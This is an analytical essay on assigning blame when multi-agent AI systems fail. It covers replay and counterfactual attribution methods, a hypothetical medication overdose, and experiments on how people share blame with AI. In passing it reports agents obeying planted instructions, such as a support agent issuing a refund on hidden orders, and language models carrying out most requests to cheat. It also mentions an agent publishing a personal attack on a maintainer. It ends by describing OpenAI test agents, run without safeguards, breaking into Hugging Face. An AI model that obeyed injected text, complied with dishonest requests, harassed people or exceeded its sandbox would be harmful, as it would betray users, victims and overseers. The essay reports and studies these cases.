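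The traces can be incomplete records even of the agents. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) estimates that in at least 21 per cent of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from the agents' outputs without also seeing their inputs.

Mistakes would also matter more outside a laboratory. DeFA's best agent accuracy on Who&When was 72.3 per cent, so it named the wrong agent in more than a quarter of those traces. That accuracy may be acceptable for choosing where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for making a company pay, and it falls well short of the Blackstone principle that an innocent party should not be blamed.

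A perfect score would not show that anyone was blameworthy. The decisive step is defined causally, as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The definition does not consider whether anyone could have foreseen the mistake. Zhang and colleagues call the agent that made it the "failure-responsible agent", but Porter and colleagues would say that an AI agent cannot deserve blame at all. Someone can also behave badly without taking a decisive step in the trace, as the pharmacist does by habitually ignoring flags.

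A trace of the overdose might record the pharmacist's approval as a single timestamped click. It would not record the years of needless flags before that click, what managers knew about them, or the decision to connect two agents that nobody had tested together. Who&When includes the written instructions for each automatically assembled team, so a reader could sometimes notice that an agent failed because its instructions were bad. But the answer still has to be one of the agents. If an engineer had designed the planning agent's messages with no field for a unit, the correct answer would be the planning agent, not the engineer.

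## Tests that rerun events with one thing changed

A finished trace records only one course of events, so it contains both what caused the failure and what merely accompanied it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell the two apart just by reading the trace. It points out that the MAST researchers often found failures to check results in successful runs too, so finding one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

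Counting over many traces can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at 9,199 runs in which planted instructions had led an agent to act unsafely. The instructions had arrived in a reply from an outside service in 84.9 per cent of these runs, but that doesn't show that this route is more dangerous, because the test's designers had used it in 84.6 per cent of the tasks. Adjusted for the kind of attack and the kind of harm, the odds ratio between this route and the others was 1.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which means this route could be either more or less dangerous than the others.

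The alternative to reading traces is to run the events again with one thing changed. *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, finds that traces are much better for identifying the type of failure than the step where it occurred, and concludes that locating the step requires running the system again.

### The procedure

1. Restore the situation just before the suspected step, including files, databases, the running program and everything the agent had seen. An investigator can load a saved checkpoint or feed the system its recorded results in order. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a strict form of the second method, which stops if any request differs from the recorded one.
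2. Change one thing, such as an agent's action, a tool's result or a message.
3. Let the system continue live, so that later agents respond to the change.
4. Repeat, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The result is a failure rate.
5. Do all of this again with nothing changed, and compare the two rates.

The change can be as small as the stated source of a claim. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The model corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In a delegation chain, whether an agent questions a number may likewise depend on where the number seems to come from.

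The unchanged control is necessary because a failed run may succeed on a second attempt by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections at a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If a plain rerun succeeds one time in five, five useless corrections would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Rerunning everything after breaking a rule can also mislead, because the earlier agents write new reports that could change the outcome. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) avoids this by continuing from one fixed starting point with the rule intact, broken and restored.

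Some failures have no decisive step. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a given point in a run with the chance of failure from the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point from which failure was more likely, 5 were failures from the start, and 7 gave unstable results. When an agent was never able to do the task, it makes more sense to ask who gave it the task than which step went wrong.

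### Adding an error to a successful run

In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a collection of failed runs by replaying successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, inserting one error there and letting the runs continue. They kept only the runs that then failed, as *ReCast* explains, which left 12,326. Each label in the published dataset, *whowhen pro*, gives the step, the kind of error (such as a communication failure or over-reliance on other agents) and, where there are several agents, the agent. These labels are based on runs that took place, unlike the original Who&When labels, which are based on experts' opinions about what would have happened.

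The labels are good evidence about the inserted errors, but Duan and colleagues found that such errors are unusually easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain that the researchers produced each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. In two of the agent systems, a simple classifier found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs by looking only at the words of one step's reasoning at a time, without comparing them with anything earlier. GPT-4.1, which read whole traces, found the step in 58.8 per cent of runs from one of these systems.

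In that system, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the error because of how the runs resumed. Models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. On another collection, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7 per cent of the inserted errors and 20 per cent of the natural ones.

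### Repairing a failed run

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from failed runs and try to repair them. They had to generate new failures because the published Who&When traces contain only the agents' messages, which are not enough to restart a run. A language model divides each trace into attempts at the task and picks out a suspect step in each. It then rewrites the orchestrating agent's plan or instruction at that step, and the system runs from there three times.

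The resumed runs succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on two sets of harder questions, 27.5 per cent on an easier set and 49 per cent on mathematics problems. Some of these successes are probably luck. The agents had solved 91 per cent of the mathematics problems at the first attempt, so they might have solved many of the rest by simply trying again, and the main results include no control run to test this.

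Ma and colleagues also use the reruns to judge each suspicion. They call it validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and refuted if the agents follow the edit but make little progress. On the harder questions, they validated about 15 per cent of suspicions and refuted 14 to 21 per cent. Between 58 and 67 per cent were inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the web-browsing agent could only scroll one screen at a time.

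Any of several changes could often prevent the same failure. If a change prevents the failure, that shows somebody could have avoided it at that step, but not that the step was a mistake. For example, adding a check can prevent a later failure even if nothing had gone wrong by that point.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the same model decide again at one step, rather than supplying a better action, and measures how often the outcome is still bad. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with hidden instructions to issue a refund, decides to obey, and carries out the harm one step later by issuing the refund command.

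A new decision at an early step also changes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' definition uses the earliest decisive mistake, so the two methods can attribute the same failure to different agents.

Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known answers. In one model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The Shapley version of the method gave the steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each, while testing one step at a time gave scores that were too high in total.

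*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rerun to improve the diagnosis. Its method identifies a suspect step, inserts a repair message tailored to that diagnosis, and revises the diagnosis based on whether the outcome changes. On four collections, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model as auditor, with the largest gains on structured tool use. The controls were a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the repaired runs used a randomness setting of 0 and the controls 0.2, so the message was not the only difference between them.

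Replay can also grade the diagnoses that models make from traces. *ReplayRCA* (2026) has a model name a step and a better action, then tests that action by running it. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the control, which repeats the original action from the same restored point. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. Always naming the last step therefore lowers the score here, although it beat every other method against some answer keys. A model's diagnosis of any single case was far less reproducible than its overall score, which is a serious weakness for an inquiry because it usually has only one case.

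### Errors that an agent inherits

An agent may fail because of the work an earlier agent left behind. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ChainSWE* with 304 real software bugs, arranged in 100 chains in which later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. The agent started each bug with either the human developers' correct fixes for all the earlier bugs or whatever the previous agent sessions had produced. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing their memory, the success rate per bug was 58.9 per cent with the developers' fixes and 36.5 per cent with the previous agents' work.

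When the earlier bugs had been fixed correctly, GPT-5.5 solved 61.2 per cent of first bugs and 75.9 per cent of third bugs, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. When it worked from inherited code, it did just as well on first bugs, where there was nothing to inherit, but solved only 28.2 per cent of third bugs. Letting the agent keep its earlier conversations raised the overall average only slightly, to 36.9 per cent.

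Jin and colleagues then examined 663 failures on later bugs and found that 318 (48 per cent) became successes when the agent started from correct code. They attribute these 318 failures to the inherited state. The average drop is strong evidence that inherited errors matter, but the cause of any one failure is less certain, because an agent may fail a bug on one run and pass it on another by chance.

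Where the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, omissions were the cause about nine times as often as unnecessary changes. In one chain, the correct fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later agent changed the right file correctly and still failed the test. A trace of the later session alone would wrongly make the later agent look responsible. The earlier agent isn't clearly at fault either, since Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests enforce requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

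### Whether the copy matches the original

All of these methods assume that the restored situation is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, either 5 or 20 per cent of the time. A fixed script replaced the language model, so the agent added no randomness. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each and compared them with the original run, which had continued without being restored.

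The five copies matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the problem. The program used a sequence of pseudo-random numbers to determine which tool calls would fail, and the saved file did not record the program's position in that sequence, so every copy started from the same wrong place. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, every copy matched the live run.

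One proposed reporting standard has two parts. First, a claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should rest on reruns from a restored state with that thing removed, replaced or attributed to a different source. An estimate is also acceptable if researchers have validated the method against such reruns. Second, the claim should come with a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between the original run and an unedited restored copy. A claim about the exact course of one run requires an exact match. For a claim about probabilities, the restored runs need only behave like live ones on average, within a margin set in advance.

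Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that none of the replay methods they examined, including the four above, reports such a certificate. They have not yet applied the full standard themselves. In their experiment, the script retried failed tools until they worked, so the mismatches never changed the final grade. It is therefore unclear how often a poor copy would reverse a conclusion. Still, comparing an unedited copy with the original is a modest precaution when the result could cost a company money.

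### The overdose, replayed

Suppose an investigator could restore the overdose case to the moment before the planning agent copied the weight, and could also control how the pharmacist behaves. The case's fixed rule gives these results:

| What the investigator changes | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No flag, and the pharmacist approves | Overdose |
| The planning agent keeps the unit | The dosing agent calculates correctly | Right dose |
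| The dosing agent raises a flag | The pharmacist ignores it | Overdose |
| The pharmacist acts on flags | There is no flag to act on | Overdose |
| Both safeguards work | The pharmacist stops the order | Right dose |

An investigator who changed one thing at a time would wrongly clear both safeguards and blame only the planning agent. Under DoVer's rules, the suspicion about the missing flag would probably count as refuted, because the dosing agent followed the edit and the child still received an overdose. As the last row shows, each safeguard looks useless only because the other one had failed. The same difficulty led Halpern and Pearl to widen the but-for test.

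The remedy is to test combinations of changes too. This is easy with three parties, but a long trace has far too many combinations to rerun. An investigator would have to choose which to test, and safeguards that depend on each other are a sensible place to start.

Real pharmacists are also less predictable than the rule. If this pharmacist acted on one flag in ten, adding a flag would prevent a tenth of the overdoses. Three reruns would have only a 27 per cent chance of showing at least one prevented overdose, so a test this small would probably clear the dosing agent by mistake.

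### What a rerun cannot supply

An investigator can't rerun the pharmacist's decision, because the pharmacist now knows about the overdose and would read the next flag differently. The investigator could substitute a simulated pharmacist, or use the hospital's records of how often pharmacists acted on flags, but the result would describe a typical pharmacist instead of this one. Actions in the world are equally hard to repeat. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

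An agent's behavior may be impossible to reproduce exactly if it uses a model that another company hosts. Shah explains that a hosted model's output can vary even with its randomness set to zero, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups customers' requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same random seed, and none of four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched. The sample is small, but it suggests that an inquiry will often be able to establish only probabilities. If the planning agent lost the unit in 3 of 100 reruns, investigators could estimate how prone it was to the error, but they still wouldn't know why it made the error that day.

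The result of a rerun also depends on what the investigator substitutes for the original behaviour. In the overdose case, the harm still occurs if the dosing agent raises a flag, but not if it refuses. A rerun can show what would have happened under either standard, but not which standard the dosing agent's developer should have met.

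## Experiments on how people share out blame and control

Reruns can show what would have prevented an overdose, but people still have to judge who deserves criticism for it. Psychologists study such judgments by having participants read about a mistake and rate everyone involved. Other researchers study how much influence people have when they work with automated systems, how they behave when a machine acts for them, and what it is like to answer for its decisions.

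### Sharing the blame with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants. In one of the stories, all set in a bank, participants imagine that they work in the loan department, "teamed up with" either a colleague or an AI system. The team checks each applicant's documents and decides how much to lend. Later the bank receives complaints that borrowing limits depended on applicants' backgrounds instead of their ability to repay, and an audit finds the team responsible. Participants never learn which team member made the mistake.

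They then moved a slider between the two members to show who was more responsible. In the table, 100 means all the responsibility belongs to the person being judged and 0 means it all belongs to the teammate.

| Mistake | Person judged | Teammate is an AI system | Teammate is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 1) | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information (experiment 2) | Another employee | 65 | 51 |
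| Wrong file numbers (experiment 2) | Another employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay (experiment 3) | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | Another employee | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | Participant | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the person more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. The standardised effect, which divides the gap by the spread of the answers, ranged from 0.24 (small) to 0.71 (fairly large). The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference, although the wrong file numbers only caused another team to work overtime. Participants were more lenient towards themselves than towards another employee, but having an AI teammate shifted both judgments by a similar amount.

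In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility on average, so people do not always hold themselves more responsible than the AI. Their answers also varied much more than those of participants with a human teammate. In the story about falsified information, the standard deviation was about 23 points with an AI teammate and 11 with a human one. Participants mostly gave two human teammates similar shares but disagreed about how to treat an AI.

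Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see the AI as constrained by its instructions and its place in the organisation, so they look to the human for the decision. In the second experiment, participants also compared how autonomous the two teammates were, and the human scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another person. These ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12.2-point effect, or less than half. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. A stronger test would vary how much freedom the AI has in the story. Two rival explanations had less support. An AI teammate did not make participants feel significantly more threatened in their self-worth. Participants did think the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague,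 but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues say that the rational answer was an even split, because the stories gave no reason to blame either teammate. That is doubtful, since anyone who agrees with Porter and colleagues that AI systems cannot be blameworthy has a good reason to move the slider all the way to the human. The slider also gave participants no way to blame the bank that paired the teammates or the company that built the system. Part of the effect may therefore come from participants who thought the AI could not be blamed and had only the human left to choose. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

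### One bank hack, told in several ways

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants exactly what each party had done. A user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45.

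Later studies changed the instruction and swapped the roles. In some versions Brown tells the AI explicitly to break into accounts at the bank. In others the AI gives the instruction, vague or explicit, and Brown does the hacking. The average blame ratings were:

| Instruction | Who gives it | Who hacks the bank | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Brown | AI | 50 | 74 |
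| Vague | AI | Brown | 26 | 94 |
| Explicit | Brown | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Explicit | AI | Brown | 57 | 87 |

Participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, human or AI, when the instruction was vague. When it was explicit, they put more blame on Brown in either role. The party who carries out the act therefore does not always get the most blame.

Throughout the table, Brown received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in the same role and with the same kind of instruction. These comparisons use separate groups of participants from different studies, and the second group was about seven years older on average, but age seems unlikely to explain gaps this large. The AI that orders the hacking is also described as "rogue", which should if anything have raised its blame.

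Carro and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the theft would have been without each party. When Brown ordered the AI to hack, participants rated the theft about equally unlikely without Brown (24) and without the AI (22). Yet they rated Brown's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62, and the gap in blame was twice as wide. People evidently use more than the but-for test when they judge causation. Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI following a precise order seems to lack autonomy, so people trace the act back to whoever gave the order.

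However, the AI's blame did not keep rising with its autonomy. In one version, Brown only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides on its own to seek power and to steal money for that purpose. Its blame rating was 73, almost the same as when Brown had asked it to make money. Participants may have cared about who chose the crime and very little about who chose the goal.

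### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

Two further studies by Carro and Lagnado come closer to a delegation chain, one of them by adding the AI's developer. In the version with an explicit instruction, the developer knows from testing that the system can suggest attacks on banks, but releases it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave Brown a blame rating of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. They thought the developer was best able to foresee the outcome, even though it was further from the theft than the AI.

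In the version with a vague instruction, the developer fails to test security adequately, and Brown leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping. The developer says that users are supposed to watch the system continuously. This story makes Brown look worse than the original did, but his blame rating fell from 50 to 36. Adding the developer to the story reduced the blame for Brown, but the AI's rating changed much less.

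The other study divides the AI into a language model that plans the hack and a software tool that carries it out. When the instruction was vague, people gave the model a blame rating of 70 and the tool 79, compared with 74 for the undivided AI. Brown's rating fell from 50 to 28. In the Shapley calculation for the overdose, by contrast, a company reduced its total share by presenting one product as two agents. In this study, people blamed each part about as much as the undivided AI and blamed the user less. A company that tried this defence in public might therefore draw more attention to its product.

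When the instruction was explicit, dividing the AI made little difference, and Brown received a rating of 93. People seem to find a deliberate human order so important that the number of machines between it and the harm hardly matters.

### Why the results differ

Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI teammate increases a person's responsibility, whereas the participants in Carro and Lagnado's first study blamed the AI more than the person. These findings are compatible because Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who works with an AI to a person who works with another person, while Carro and Lagnado compared the person to the AI. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, which comes closer to Nyilasy and colleagues' comparison, they also found that people are harsher on a human than on an AI in the same position.

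Blame also depends on what participants know about the mistake. In the loan stories nobody knows who was at fault, while in the bank hack the AI plainly chose to commit a crime. Awad and colleagues (2020) varied this directly in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, where participants read about pedestrians killed by cars that a person and a machine controlled together. If only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less. This fits both newer sets of results reasonably well, since people blame whoever they can see made a particular error and tend to favour the machine when the fault is shared.

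The type of scale could also exaggerate the difference. When participants use a single slider, any responsibility they take from the AI has to go to the person, whereas separate scales let them blame both heavily, or neither.

Earlier findings vary, though. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed humans less than the systems. They also cite a healthcare study in which the two received similar blame, and an agricultural study in which a robot received less blame than a person or a company for the same decision.

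These results suggest that the way people first hear about the overdose would affect whom they blame, even if what they hear is true. If the hospital announced only that a pharmacist and an AI system had approved a wrong dose, the case would resemble the loan experiments, and people would probably put much of the blame on the pharmacist. If it announced that an AI agent had lost the unit of weight, they would probably put more of it on the AI.

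These experiments may not reliably predict how people would react to a real case. The participants were online volunteers who spoke English as their first language, and they read a few paragraphs about a bank. Most of the stories involved one person and one AI system, with no managers, other companies or years of ignored alarms. People might also judge differently if someone could lose a job because of their answers.

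The experiments also cannot establish what is fair. Participants rated the AI's blame at 74 for hacking the bank after a vague request, while Porter and colleagues would presumably say the correct rating is 0. Asking more participants would not settle that disagreement. Common judgments still matter in practice because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, including decisions by juries that divide fault by percentage.

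### Measuring how much the human decides

Observers in these experiments guess how much control a person had. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate it. They measure a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automated system's output is known. If the output always determines the action, the person has no causal responsibility by this measure.

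Let Y be the system's output, such as a flag or no flag, and let Z be the final action, such as approving or rejecting an order. Then

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each possible action. Entropy is 0 if the action is always the same and 1 bit if two actions are equally likely. H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains when Y is known, averaged over the possible outputs.

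Suppose a dosing agent flags 20 of every 100 orders. A pharmacist rejects half of the flagged orders and approves all the others.

1. The pharmacist rejects 10 orders in 100, so H(Z) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.
2. If there is no flag, approval is certain and the remaining entropy is 0. If there is a flag, both actions are equally likely and it is 1 bit. The average is H(Z | Y) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits.
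3. The pharmacist's responsibility is 0.2 / 0.47 ≈ 0.43.

A pharmacist who rejected every flagged order and no others would score 0, while one whose decisions were unrelated to the flags would score 1.

The score measures independence, not good judgment. A pharmacist who rejected orders by rolling a die would score 1. A careful pharmacist who rechecked every order would score 0 for any period in which the agent made no mistakes and the two always agreed. The pharmacist in the overdose case approves everything, so H(Z) is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, but the approval step clearly does nothing even without a score.

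Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which applies to one known event. Douer and Meyer's measure is an average over many future events, so it is more useful for designing an approval step than for investigating one overdose. It also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time, which isn't true if a pharmacist gradually stops reading flags.

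The measure is most useful for separating the responsibility that comes with an assigned role from causal responsibility for what happens, a distinction Douer and Meyer make. A hospital can quickly make a pharmacist formally responsible for every approval, but giving the pharmacist any real influence may require better information, more time and fewer needless flags.

### Influence and the feeling of influence

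Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on people. In the first of two experiments, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors who had to reject rectangles that probably came from a defective batch, in which the rectangles were generally longer. For half of the students, the lengths in the two batches overlapped a great deal, which made the task hard. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification of each item. Each student worked with both a weak system, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and an accurate one, which classified 87 per cent correctly.

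The students gained or lost points for each decision. For each combination, Douer and Meyer calculated how much responsibility a perfectly rational person would have and compared it with how much the students' decisions showed they had.

| Task | Automated system | Ideal responsibility | Actual responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
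| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students relied more on the accurate system, as the model predicted. But when the task was hard and the system was accurate, they overruled it far too often, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

A person who cannot judge the cases well should therefore contribute very little when working with a much better system. Their approval adds almost nothing if they follow the system, and may make the results worse if they don't. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the approver knows something that the system doesn't, such as what the patient looks like.

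The students also rated their own contribution on scales from 1 to 7. These ratings correlated strongly with the model's predictions, so the students noticed, at least roughly, when the system was doing most of the work. The ratings cannot be used to measure the gap between felt and actual responsibility, because a 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any percentage. The questions covered reliance, such as whether the student had relied more on the system than on their own abilities, but not guilt. People could accurately report that they had contributed little and still feel guilty about a bad result.

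### Letting a machine do the cheating

People who delegate a task decide what to ask for, and that affects how much they deserve blame. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as the number reported for each roll. They could therefore earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them. How they instructed the machine made an enormous difference to the share of participants who were honest:

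- **Reporting the rolls themselves:** about 95 per cent were honest.
- **Writing a rule for each possible roll:** about 75 per cent.
- **Choosing example data to train the machine:** about 50 per cent.
- **Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit":** about 15 per cent.

The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar. The machines were simple programs, so the effect does not depend on how advanced the AI is.

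Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. This plausibly explains the results for the dial, but it doesn't explain why people who wrote rules, and so had to state each lie outright, still cheated much more than people who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected that result. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

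Together with the bank hack, these results show a perverse incentive to give AI vague instructions, which make dishonest results more likely and reduce the blame on the person who gives them. Brown's blame rating was 87 when he ordered the AI to break into accounts and 50 when he asked it to make money quickly. The reduction in blame may be smaller for someone who deliberately turns a dial to "maximize profit", since observers could easily guess what that person wanted. A record of the instruction and of the alternatives on the screen would help an investigator distinguish these cases.

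In later experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty in the die-roll task, and there was no clear evidence that they asked more of it of machines than they asked of people. In a tax game, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and people to declare 85 per cent, a small difference. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax game. These models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The most effective safeguard was to forbid the specific lie at the end of the user's instruction, but somebody would have to anticipate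 each lie.

A human subordinate who refuses an improper request is a safeguard that an organisation may not know it has. If an AI agent that always obeys replaces that person, the manager who made the request becomes more clearly responsible, but harm also becomes more likely.

Delegating to machines can make people behave better rather than worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a group game. It also describes an older experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money tended to choose those who would give away the least.

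### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Employees have to face customers every day, unlike laboratory participants, who can leave after an hour. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used automated systems in their jobs. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs where a system made schedules or recommended decisions, including two crew members at a chain.

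The doctors used AI as an assistant that suggested diagnoses or marked possible abnormalities on scans. The doctors made the decisions and were accountable for them. They wanted to know when the system was likely to be wrong, for example because a patient's scan differed from its training data.

The bank workers had less power. An automated system approved or refused loans, and they had to tell the customer. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and could only apologize. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters, where they thought the system had left out something important but had little opportunity to add the facts or change the result. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record".

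In the third group, everyone expected workers to follow the system's output. A recruiting director said that the team usually followed the AI's recommendation and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Such workers can formally overrule the system, but they feel they must justify doing so. A crew member said that after somebody came to check whether they were following the system, they followed it for a while and then went back to doing as they liked.

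A person's approval of a harmful decision proves less if they would have needed a good explanation to reject it but none to approve it. An investigator should therefore ask what would have happened to a pharmacist who rejected an order, as well as whether the screen had a reject button.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the general problem that workers answer for outcomes the system now decides. The interviews are good evidence that this happens, but not of how often. Each arrangement appeared mainly in one kind of job, so some of the differences may come from banking or medicine rather than from the AI's role. The researchers did not interview the people who decided to introduce these systems, their designers, or the affected customers and patients. The project published its first results in 2024, so the interviews cover lending, scheduling and diagnostic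 software, not chains of recent AI agents.

A larger study had similar findings. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that organisations expected workers to justify and defend decisions made by AI. When workers learned nothing new from discussing these decisions, having to explain them often put pressure on the workers to accept them.

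### Testing the moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes an operator who is blamed for a system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to military teams and describes several ways operators end up in this position. They may understand what is happening but feel like a cog in the machine, have to decide too quickly, react late because the system has always worked before, or receive the wrong information. The pharmacist in the overdose case had the wrong information because no flag appeared.

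The idea makes one claim about control and another about blame. On control, Douer and Meyer's experiment shows that a person's ideal contribution can be as low as 12 per cent even when that person makes the final decision. The students in that situation, however, kept 46 per cent of the influence and made more mistakes as a result, so they would deserve some of the blame for those mistakes. The bank workers had much less influence and fit Elish's description better.

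The evidence on blame is mixed. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants shifted responsibility towards the human when nobody knew who had made the mistake, as Elish's idea predicts. But Brown, who went shopping while the AI robbed a bank, received a blame rating of only 36, about half the AI's. He was not a professional operator, but he had neglected a duty to watch the system, and participants could easily have made him the scapegoat.

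The results most likely differ because participants in the bank hack experiment knew about a careless developer, while the loan stories mentioned nobody outside the team. If so, operators are most at risk of being blamed when they are the only people the public can see. This is usually the case after a hospital accident, where the family has met the staff but has never heard of the software companies. Naming every organisation in the delegation chain from the start might protect operators better than appeals for sympathy, but no experiment here has tested this. Nor has any measured both a person's actual influence and the blame they received in the same case, which a proper test of Elish's idea requires. The interviews do not fill this gap, because having to explain a refusal to an angry customer is unpleasant but is not the same as being blamed for harm.

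Some current advice could create more crumple zones. According to SmarterArticles, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommended in September 2026 that organisations name a human accountable for every decision. They also recommended that developers and deployers share responsibility, but that is much harder to arrange than naming an employee. Thompson also wanted organisations to name people, but he wanted those overseers to have the job of correcting the structure. If a pharmacist is accountable for every dose but cannot change how the agents exchange weights or how often they raise needless flags, naming the pharmacist only decides in advance who will be blamed.

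## Investigations of two incidents in 2026

Participants in those experiments learned all the facts from a few paragraphs. After a real incident, somebody has to find out who took part and what they knew. Two incidents from 2026 required very different amounts of this work. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In February, a single agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whose case Nguyen and colleagues used to try out their questions.

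### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. It wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards included in the versions its customers use.

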